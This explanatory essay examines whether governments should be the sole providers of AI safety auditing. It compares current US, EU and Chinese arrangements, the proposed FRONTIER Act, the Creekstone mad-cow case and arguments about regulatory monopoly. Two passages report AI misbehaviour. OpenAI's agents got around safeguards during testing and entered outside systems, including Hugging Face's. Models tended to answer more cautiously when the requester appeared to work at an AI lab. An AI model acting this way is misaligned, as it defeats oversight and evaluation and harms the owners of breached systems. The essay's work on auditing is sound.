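# Should the State Be the Only Provider of AI Safety Auditing and Governance?

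## AI audits and who carries them out today

AI safety auditing is the outside examination of AI systems and the companies that build them, to find out whether the systems are as safe as their makers claim. Most of the demand concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies behind them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These systems can write software, draft contracts and operate a computer for a user. Their breadth makes them useful but also worrying, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an attacker as easily as a defender.

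Governments can test AI systems themselves, require companies to hire private auditors, or license auditors. They could also ban everyone but the state from auditing. Whether a government could justify such a ban depends a good deal on what auditing involves and who already does it.

### Evaluations, audits, certificates and licenses

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might have a model attack a simulated company network and count how often it breaks in, or phrase a request for help with a nerve agent in a hundred different ways and record how often the model refuses.

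In an AI audit, an outside auditor checks a developer's systems, practices or safety claims against a standard and reports where they fall short. The evidence may include evaluation results, interviews, internal records and incident reports. A company can do well on an evaluation and badly in an audit if, for example, its model refuses every request for weapons advice but its staff skipped the pre-release review that company policy requires.

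A certification is the auditor's formal statement, after the audit, that the developer has met the standard. A license is permission from a public authority. In the American proposals, the auditor usually needs a license and the AI model does not. An enforcement decision, such as a fine or an order to take a model offline, has legal force, and only a body with legal powers can make one.

People in the field use terms such as "audit" and "assessment" loosely, so a promise to "hire an auditor" can mean a great deal or very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), for example, treats "third-party assessment" as a family of related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field has no agreed standard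 for a rigorous audit. Auditors do not even agree on what they need to see, which could include a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), internal test results and incident reports. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents are close to useless without access to the staff who can explain them.

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The average effects were small, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Evaluators may therefore be measuring behavior that ordinary users never see, and Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to fix this. Government testers would face the same problem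 as private ones.

### Five functions

The work of governing AI safety breaks down into five functions:

1. Writing standards: settling what counts as safe enough, and what a developer must do to show it.
2. Collecting evidence: running evaluations, reading records, interviewing staff.
3. Judging the evidence: concluding whether the developer has met the standard.
4. Deciding on release: permitting or forbidding the use of a model.
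5. Enforcing the decision: fining, suspending or prosecuting those who ignore it.

One body could hold all five, but they can also be divided, as they are for American company accounts. Private accounting firms examine the books and give an opinion on them, standards boards write the rules, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, punishes breaches. The demand that "the state should audit AI" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that officials should run the tests, or only that they should have the final say on what the results mean. Few people would want a private firm to enforce the rules by ordering a model off the market, but they could still accept a private firm running the tests.

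### Who does the work now

AI developers carry out most audits themselves. They write their own safety policies, run most of the tests on their own models, judge the results and decide when to release. California built on this arrangement in a 2025 law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

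Events in 2026 made that trust harder to sustain. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and entered outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MLex (2026) links such incidents to policymakers' growing reluctance to let companies assess themselves.

The outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident was METR, an American non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do without human help. METR says it takes no money from frontier labs. Apollo Research, based in London, specializes in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. There are also commercial evaluators, such as the defense contractor Booz Allen. Its head of AI complains that many existing tests look only at performance; some of them began as ways to market new models (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted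 AI cops*).

All these organizations collect and assess evidence. None can compel a developer to grant access, so how deeply they can investigate depends on what the developer agrees to show them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most generous offer so far in September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary material, but could not suppress a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

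Two state institutes do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. Both test frontier models by agreement with the developers, and neither can block a release. CAISI's position is weak because the executive branch created it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had a bill before it that would establish a similarly named Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute.

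### The American position in December 2026

Federal policy so far rests on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration then kept the details of its review process private. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish them, arguing that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews frontier models.

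A broader accord followed at the end of that month. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

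The accord leaves the five functions almost entirely to the companies. They choose the auditor, set the internal standards and decide on release. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company that signed a contract on December 31 for a narrow, slow review would have met its commitment. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was weighing whether to make the commitments legally binding, but in September it leaned toward letting the companies police themselves.

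In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require AI audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. The act also sets rules for the auditors' access and the publication of their results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act.

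California took a different route with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs). In general, an IVO is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against set safety outcomes, though California's version is looser. The law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors as IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

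SB 813 was originally much stronger. The earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the first would have had the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have received a rebuttable legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. A later version proposed a state commission to develop auditing standards, but legislators removed it on August 24. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed that change but still called the bill premature. The revisions removed the bill's largest roles for private certifiers and the state, leaving a public list of auditors whom officials consider competent.

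The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter. It requires California to open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting "covered" audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Purely scientific testing appears to fall outside that definition.

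Two other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license IVOs, and its recommendations could lead to a bill in early 2027. MLex reports that Connecticut and Virginia are among the states that have set up working groups and pilot programs on auditing and independent verification.

### The FRONTIER Act

A proposal in Congress would replace much of this state activity. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they drew a narrower bill from it, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting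 Act, or FRONTIER Act.

The bill applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the preceding three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The allocation below follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and the bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

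| Function | Who would hold it under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Writing standards | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets minimum requirements. Developers write their own safety frameworks within them, and IVOs propose their own test methods. |
| Collecting evidence | Private auditors examine large developers once a year. Very large developers must also retain a licensed IVO, which can see unredacted records at any time. |
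| Judging the evidence | The auditor judges whether the developer has followed its framework. The IVO judges whether its safeguards are adequate. |
| Deciding on release | The developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk. |
| Enforcing the decision | The Secretary issues suspension orders. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general pursue civil penalties for breaches of the audit and verification duties. |

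The IVO has a harder task than the auditor. It must assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Weighing the benefits against the remaining risk is a judgment about values as much as about engineering, and the bill initially assigns it to a private organization.

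An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO has no power to act on the finding itself, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding, and the Secretary must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

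The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. It has support from the industry it would regulate, including OpenAI, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But progress has been slow. The bill was referred to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

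### Europe, China and the division of labor

The European Union gives public officials more power over general-purpose models than any American law does. Under its AI Act, developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm must evaluate them, and the EU's code of practice expects companies that sign it to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. The European Commission's AI Office can also run evaluations itself or appoint experts, and the Commission can impose fines and restrict a model's availability on the EU market. Private firms approved by national authorities certify some high-risk products, while the act reserves a few assessments for public authorities.

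In China, the state reviews generative AI services before their public release. Companies test their services against national standards, or pay a third party to do it, and submit the results to the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Its officials run their own tests, which cover political content as well as security, before they register a service. Much of the evidence still comes from the companies and the testers they hire.

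American policy is moving towards private auditors under public oversight, where officials license the auditors, register them or act on their warnings. But governments already do some of the most sensitive testing themselves. CAISI and the UK institute test frontier models, sometimes before release, to see whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Judging the models' answers can require classified knowledge.

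## Kinds of exclusion, from licensing auditors to banning private ones

"State-only auditing" can mean that only officials may approve a model, or that it is a crime for private researchers to test one. A state can also limit private auditors in several milder ways. These rules are easiest to compare by whom they penalize and for what.

### Six arrangements

1. Public supply: the state runs its own tests alongside everyone else's, as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI do. The law threatens no one for testing or for turning the government's testers away. The only compulsion is the tax that pays for them.
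2. Required audits: a developer faces a penalty if it fails to get an audit. Illinois has chosen this arrangement. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the Illinois audits begin in 2028 and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the act names no body to approve them.
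3. Licensing: only auditors whom the state has approved can do certain work or offer certain legal advantages. If the license is compulsory, an unlicensed auditor breaks the law by taking the job.
4. Exclusive legal effect: anyone may test, but only the state's finding permits or forbids release. The penalty falls on a developer that releases a model without approval. An auditor who publicly disagrees with the state risks nothing.
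5. Reserved access: only state auditors may see certain models, data or secrets, such as classified material. The law threatens people who obtain the material without permission or pass it on.
6. Activity ban: a private party that tests or audits a model faces a fine or prison, even if the test involves no secrets and nobody relies on the result.

The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but a government can adopt a severe arrangement without the milder ones. Public supply barely excludes private firms, although a free government test may take customers away from them.

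### Liberties and powers

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated several things that people loosely call "rights", including liberties and powers. A person has a liberty (Hohfeld called it a "privilege") to do something when they have no duty not to do it. A person has a power when they can change someone's legal position, for instance by creating or lifting a duty. A dinner guest has the liberty to say that a defendant is guilty, but this doesn't change the defendant's legal position, because only a court has the power to convict.

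Testing an AI model is a liberty in this sense. Approving a model for release is a power, at least where the law requires approval, because the approval lifts the developer's duty to keep the model off the market. An activity ban takes away the liberty to test, while exclusive legal effect lets private auditors keep testing but withholds the power to approve. Someone who defies an activity ban may go to prison. If a private auditor issues an "approval" without the power to do so, it has no legal effect, and the auditor faces no penalty unless they were pretending to be an official.

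The two policies therefore need different defenses. A defender of exclusive legal effect has to explain why developers should need permission, and why officials should be the ones to give it. The usual answer is that deciding which risks the public must bear is a public function. Even if it is right, that answer doesn't support an activity ban, because private test results bind nobody and officials can keep the final decision however many private testers there are. A defender of a ban would have to show that private testing, or the information it produces, does enough harm to justify punishing people for it.

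Exclusive legal effect is still coercive because it stops a developer from selling its product and deprives private certifiers of the most valuable thing they could offer. But outsiders can keep looking for problems and reporting them, which matters a great deal if the official auditor has made a mistake.

### Drug approval

Drug approval is the most familiar example of exclusive legal effect. In the United States, drug companies run clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules and submit the results to the agency, which decides whether they may sell the drug. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group critical of large AI companies, attributes much of the FDA's strength to this control over which drugs can be sold.

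Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites drug trials as evidence that other high-stakes industries do not leave companies to evaluate their own risks. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies are responsible for the trials, though they cannot act on their own favorable conclusions. Doctors and academics are free to study a drug and argue that the FDA got it wrong. Their articles cannot take the drug off the market, but they may persuade the FDA to do so.

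The FDA can also take away a liberty through debarment, which AI Now describes as the power to bar a person or company from FDA-regulated work, permanently or for a fixed period, because of illegal conduct. A clinical investigator who falsified records could lose a career this way. Debarment is severe, but it applies to particular people or companies that have done something wrong, whereas an activity ban on AI testing would apply to every private tester, including the careful ones.

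An AI version of drug approval would let developers and their evaluators collect the evidence, but forbid release without an agency's approval. Deciding when to require approval would be harder than it is for drugs, which have a fairly clear moment when sales begin. Many companies build AI systems for their own use, and AI Now points out that a rule covering all of them would treat Walmart as an AI company.

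### Creekstone Farms and the mad cow tests

An activity ban on safety testing has reached an American court at least once, in *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (2008), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In December 2003, mad cow disease was found in one cow in Washington State, and many countries banned or restricted American beef. Creekstone, a beef company with a plant in Kansas, estimated its losses at $200,000 a day. To win back customers, it decided to test all of the roughly 300,000 cattle it slaughtered each year, and asked the US Department of Agriculture for permission to buy the test kits.

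The department refused, and in March 2004 it restricted the sale and use of the kits to laboratories it had approved. Creekstone then tried to have its plant designated as a satellite of Kansas State University's laboratory, which was already in the government's testing program. The department turned that down too, writing that mad cow testing was "an inherently governmental function that must be conducted by Federal and State laboratories". Violating the statute behind the restriction was a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

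Creekstone wanted to test its own cattle and tell customers what it found. It was not asking for any legal power, since its results would not have replaced a government inspection and it could lawfully sell the same beef untested. Drug law lets people test but requires official approval before a sale, whereas the beef rules allowed the sale and forbade the test. A government can have either policy without the other.

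The department had a scientific argument. The rapid test usually detects the disease only in the two or three months before an animal shows symptoms, and symptoms take two to eight years to appear. Most American cattle go to slaughter before they are two. A clean result on a young animal is therefore very weak evidence that it is free of the disease, and the department worried that buyers would give the result too much weight. The major meatpackers also argued that the tests would give false assurance, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *USDA Can Block “Mad Cow” Testing*.

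The same worry applies to AI. A model that passes a weak private test may be no safer than one that never took it, and its developer could still advertise the pass. But a ban is a drastic remedy for misleading advertising, and the department could have considered a narrower rule, such as requiring a label that says the test rarely detects the disease in young cattle.

Two of the three judges sided with the department. They held that a 1913 law on animal medicines gave it the authority to restrict the kits, partly because "treatment" of animals could include diagnosis, even of a dead cow with an incurable disease. They did not decide whether the refusal was arbitrary, as Creekstone claimed, and sent the case back to the trial court. The dissenting judge thought the department had gone further than it reasonably could "in aggregating power to itself".

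In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the rule that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An agency that tried to ban private AI testing through a novel reading of an old statute might therefore have a harder time in court. For this reason, AI Now advises legislators to spell out the powers of any new AI agency.

The beef ban was also unusually easy to enforce, because testing required a kit that its manufacturer, Bio-Rad, needed a government permit to import. A similar ban on testing public chatbots would be harder to enforce, since testers need little more than an account.

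### Publishing results about a public model

Someone who asks a public chatbot a hundred questions about making explosives, counts the refusals and posts the score online has run a small evaluation. A ban broad enough to cover this would also catch journalists and ordinary users who post a chatbot's mistakes. If the ban exempted them, much private evaluation would continue.

In the United States, such a ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacies' prescription records. By that reasoning, the government would struggle to justify punishing people for publishing accurate results about a product that anyone can use. It could more easily justify stopping a tester from posting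 a working nerve-agent recipe than from reporting that the model had produced one.

*Creekstone* does not settle the question, because the company's claims concerned the statute, the regulations and administrative procedure. The company never printed a label. Exclusive legal effect mostly avoids the difficulty, since it restricts what a developer may sell and leaves outsiders free to speak. Even then, AI Now suggests that requiring approval before sale may be safer than requiring it before marketing, as the FDA does, because marketing is itself a form of speech.

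Some private testing may already be illegal as a side effect of other laws. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has prohibited using AI systems to generate child sexual abuse material, and checking whether a model will produce such material can mean producing it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows for evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) where national law provides a defense, so whether a test is legal may depend on the country where the tester works.

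### Biometric systems under the EU AI Act

The few assessments that the EU's AI Act reserves for public authorities concern biometric systems, which identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their physical traits or try to recognize their emotions. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the supplier of such a system two ways to show that it complies with the act. If the supplier has fully applied the EU's harmonized technical standards, it may assess itself. Otherwise it must use a notified body, normally one of its choice, which is an organization that national authorities have approved to do assessments. Under Article 43(1), a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

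Article 43(1) is a small-scale example of exclusive legal effect. A company selling face recognition to the police may still hire a private laboratory to test it, but the laboratory's conclusion cannot replace the public authority's. If the company has applied the standards in full, however, it can assess the system itself and avoid the authority. Oddly, then, the rule excludes private assessors in some cases where it lets the supplier judge its own system. Anyone who cites the article as a precedent for state-only auditing should probably mention this.

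The state's role may be larger in practice because the harmonized standards are late. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Article 43(1), but they postponed until December 2, 2027 the requirements that these assessments check. If the standards are still missing then, suppliers will not be able to assess their own systems, and the public authority will have to assess police systems.

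The same amendments also show how a state can keep authority over assessments while delegating the testing. They make the EU's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain high-risk systems, including some whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. But the Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, the developer pays them directly, and the Commission can take the job away if they do it badly.

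### How licensing excludes

Licensing is often good for the private auditors who get a license, but the rest lose legal standing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that hired only an unlicensed group would be breaking the law, even if that group examined the same model as a licensed IVO, found the same flaw and published a better report. The group would still be free to test models, but its work could not satisfy the developer's legal duty.

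Licenses may also give auditors advantages that unlicensed competitors cannot match. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, created a pilot program with up to five approved IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies verified by these IVOs can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. An auditor without approval cannot offer clients a comparable benefit, however good its work is. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have gone further by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct.

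California's registration law also takes away a liberty, and how much depends on which audits count as "covered". According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 covered any assessment under an "advanced safety standard", as well as checks on compliance with state law. Combined with compulsory registration, that wording could have covered much voluntary safety testing, but the final definition is narrower.

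A licensing system can become a ban without a change in the statute. The Department of Agriculture began by limiting test kits to approved laboratories, a rule that resembled licensing. Five months later it declared that only federal and state laboratories could do the testing. Private auditors who depend on official approval need to know the criteria and whether they can challenge a refusal.

### The arrangements and the five functions

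The table gives a typical version of each arrangement. Actual laws often combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Writing standards | Collecting evidence | Judging the evidence | Deciding on release | Enforcing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supply | Anyone | Anyone with access | Anyone | Developer | State, under general law |
| Required audits | State sets the audit duty; private bodies may add detail | Auditor the developer hires | Auditor the developer hires | Developer | State penalizes developers that skip the audit |
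| Licensing | State sets the terms of the license | Licensed auditors for official audits | Anyone, but only licensed auditors' findings count | Developer, unless the state steps in | State can also discipline auditors |
| Exclusive legal effect | State | Anyone, including the developer | Anyone, but only the state's finding counts | State | State penalizes unapproved release |
| Reserved access | State, for restricted material | State alone, for restricted material | State alone, for restricted material | Developer or state | State punishes unauthorized access or disclosure |
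| Activity ban | State | State alone | State alone | Developer or state | State punishes private testers |

The state handles enforcement in all of these arrangements. They differ most in who may collect evidence and whose judgment has legal effect. Under an activity ban, a government could forbid all private testing and still let developers release whatever they liked, much as the Department of Agriculture let Creekstone sell untested beef.

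### Who defends each arrangement

American legislators have mostly chosen required audits, licensing or registration. Kalkar and colleagues list eight state and federal measures as of October 2026, six of which concern approving, registering or licensing private auditors. None of the eight reserves auditing for officials, but the survey covers laws on private verifiers, so it might leave out a bill that does.

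*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends such a system, "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", in which governments set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work. It also supports private auditing as a way to keep any single institution from holding too much power over AI oversight.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue that officials should do more of the testing. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies had a larger role where the potential harm was severe and the information sensitive. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while public bodies check the auditors. The comparison does not measure which arrangement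 works best, so it is weak evidence that AI should follow aviation.

They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a company's management and security and run tests that use only a model's answers. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the public share of this work.

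Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, is warier of private governance. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Leicht objected to the early version of SB 813, which offered legal protection to certified developers. Leicht argued that lawsuits come after the harm and that only a government can step in beforehand. Leicht also feared that officials who left the work to private bodies would lose touch with the technology, but would still allow private governance provided governments seriously expanded their own capacity at the same time.

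AI Now comes closest to supporting exclusive legal effect, because it treats the FDA's approval power as a model for AI rules that large companies could not ignore. Hatheway also admires drug regulation but distrusts a review run by the government. In May 2026 the White House was considering a review of new models by the National Security Agency and other security offices, which would not necessarily have blocked a release. Hatheway argued instead for a network of university and nonprofit laboratories, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would test models and publish the results. An activity ban would remove the freedom these laboratories would need to do that work.

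None of these writers proposes criminalizing private AI testing. Both Leicht and Stein et al. expressly leave room for private auditors, and a drug-style approval system could rely on companies and their contractors for most of its evidence. Their arguments for a larger public role support public supply or exclusive legal effect, not an activity ban.

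## The inconsistency objection to state-only regulation

The inconsistency objection is that defenders of state-only regulation judge it by a standard they reject for other services or actors. Critics can ask why those defenders would reject a state monopoly on newspapers or medicines, or why people who refuse to let OpenAI check itself would let a government agency check itself. Critics can raise this objection to a state monopoly on AI auditing without knowing whether the state would do the work well.

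The inconsistency objection has three versions, which concern monopoly, motives and oversight. They rest on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Version 1: monopoly

1. Monopoly is usually bad for the people who depend on a valued service, so anyone who wants to impose one needs a special reason.
2. Regulation, including the auditing of AI systems, is a valued service.
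3. Therefore, anyone who wants the state to have a monopoly on regulation needs a special reason.

The argument is much older than AI. The Belgian economist Gustave de Molinari applied it to the protection of people and property in *The Production of Security* (1849). He started from the principle, already accepted by the free-market economists of his day, that competition lowers prices and so consumers do best when producers are free to compete. He argued that protection is a service like any other, and that no government should have the right to stop a rival from offering it. The economist Charles Dunoyer had pushed the case for free competition unusually far, but still made an exception for government functions. Molinari complained that Dunoyer never examined the grounds for this exception, and asked what "special reason" there could be for it.

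Molinari also sketched how a market in protection would work. Customers would check that a protector was strong enough to defend them and unlikely to rob them, and would compare its terms with its rivals'. They would agree in advance to accept penalties if they committed crimes themselves. If the price rose too far, they could switch to a neighboring firm. The journal's editor added a note to the essay admitting that its conclusions might appear utopian.

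In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) applies the argument to AI. He observes that Americans of both parties praise competition, yet nearly everyone assumes that regulation must come from a single provider. He asks "how many goods of similar societal value do we entrust to a monopoly?" His alternative draws on Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's idea of a regulatory market, in which developers must buy oversight from competing private regulators that the government licenses. Ball's version is voluntary, and developers who join would gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models.

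Ball asks for a justification, whereas Molinari thought he had proved that none could exist. Molinari compared economic laws to gravity, which applies to all objects. But competition lowers prices and raises quality under certain conditions, mainly that buyers can judge what they are getting and suffer if they choose badly. Where those conditions are missing, competition can fail to produce these results without contradicting any economic law.

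The answer to Ball's question is probably "quite a few". Most countries have one system of criminal courts, one army and one air traffic control service, and most towns have one set of water pipes. A second set of pipes would be wasteful, and two controllers giving conflicting orders to the same plane would be dangerous. Each of these monopolies has a special reason behind it, so they don't refute the first premise, but they show that such a reason is sometimes easy to find.

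Monopoly might also do a different kind of harm in AI auditing from the high prices that mostly worried Molinari. A company that has spent billions of dollars on AI can afford an expensive audit. It would have more reason to worry about a long queue or outdated tests, and the public would have more reason to worry about a mistake that nobody else could catch.

#### The buyer and the person protected

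Regulation can be valuable even if competition doesn't improve it. Molinari's customers buy protection for themselves, and those who choose a bad protector get robbed. An AI developer that buys an audit is mostly buying protection for other people, such as patients at a hospital that an attacker might hack using the developer's model. The patients have no say in who the auditor is. If the developer switches auditors, the new one may be more thorough, or may just ask fewer questions.

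One of Molinari's own examples has this problem. In a footnote, he quotes Adam Smith on the old English courts, which were funded by fees and competed for cases. The Court of Exchequer existed to collect the king's revenue, but it would hear an ordinary debt case if the plaintiff claimed he couldn't pay the king because the defendant hadn't paid him. Smith believed that this rivalry made the judges quicker and more impartial. But plaintiffs brought the cases, so a court that wanted more business had a reason to please them. Defendants had to accept the result, much as the public has to accept an audit that a developer has paid for.

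Ball anticipates this objection. He answers that if two developers choose the same lenient private regulator and one of them causes a serious accident, the government could revoke the regulator's license, and both developers would lose their protection from lawsuits. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator known for leniency. The threat might work less well against a regulator with many clients, because revoking its license would punish many companies that had done nothing wrong. The threat also comes from a public body with the power to revoke licenses, so the state is supplying discipline that competition alone would not.

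We need evidence from other industries to judge how lenient auditors are likely to be when developers choose and pay them. The monopoly argument requires only that the people who buy audits are not the people who benefit from them, which is a relevant difference between auditing and most services where monopoly looks bad.

#### Binding the unwilling

Rules about dangerous models also have to bind developers who don't want to follow them. Customers of Molinari's protection firms consent to penalties when they sign up, but he does not explain in his essay what gives a firm authority over a thief who never signed up with any. Ball's scheme has a milder form of this problem, because a reckless developer can stay out of it and face ordinary lawsuits instead.

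Someone therefore needs the power to compel compliance. If two bodies issue opposite orders about the same model, the law has to settle which one prevails, because a developer cannot both release a model and withhold it. This is a good reason to put a single public authority in charge of enforcement, and perhaps of the final decision on release.

It does much less to justify a monopoly on testing, because test results aren't binding. An official deciding on a release may even welcome two contradictory reports. The FRONTIER Act divides the work roughly this way.

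#### Can Ball stop short of Molinari?

Ball's own proposal keeps one monopoly, a public commission created by a legislature. Its members might include the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and people appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would license the private regulators, audit them periodically and revoke the licenses of negligent ones. States could set up their own commissions, but he would prefer a single federal one. Choosing good regulators is surely a valuable service, so his question of why a valuable service should be entrusted to a monopoly applies to the commission too.

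Ball's market depends on a licensing body whose refusal is final. If Ball followed Molinari and let licensing bodies compete as well, a private regulator that lost its license from one body could get another elsewhere, and its clients would keep their protection from lawsuits. The threat of losing a license would then do little to deter regulators from being lenient.

Or he could give a special reason for the monopoly at the top. He comes close to one in an earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*. Governments can imprison people and seize their property, he writes, so societies sensibly bind them with stable rules, even though the rules slow them down. Private bodies lack these powers, so they are freer to experiment. On this view, the state keeps the powers that rest on force, including the power to grant or remove legal protection, while other organizations compete to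 supply expertise. His 2025 paper fits this view fairly well, because its proposal would deny the commission broad authority to write rules.

That seems a reasonable place to stop, but it weakens Ball's case against monopolies that other people defend. Having accepted one special reason, he has to consider others, such as the claim by a defender of state auditing that some tests require classified information. They would then be arguing about particular functions, and Ball might win only some of those arguments.

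Molinari tried to rule out this sort of compromise by arguing that if communal production is better for security, it must be better for everything, so the choice is "complete communism or complete liberty". He gives little support for this step apart from the comparison with gravity, and many people use public courts and private bakeries without seeing a contradiction.

### Version 2: motives

1. Defenders of state-only regulation predict how AI companies and their paid auditors will actually behave, which is to protect their profits.
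2. When they turn to the state auditor, they describe how it ought to behave, which is competently and in the public interest.
3. People do not become wiser or less selfish when they take a government job.
4. Therefore, the comparison is unfair and gives no support to a state monopoly.

This version owes most to James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986. He helped to found public choice, which studies voters, politicians and officials with the tools economists use on buyers and sellers. Writing about market failure in *Public Choice*, Buchanan (2003) asks, "failure in comparison with what?" He says mid-century economists catalogued the ways real markets fell short of an ideal, then presumed that political corrections would work perfectly.

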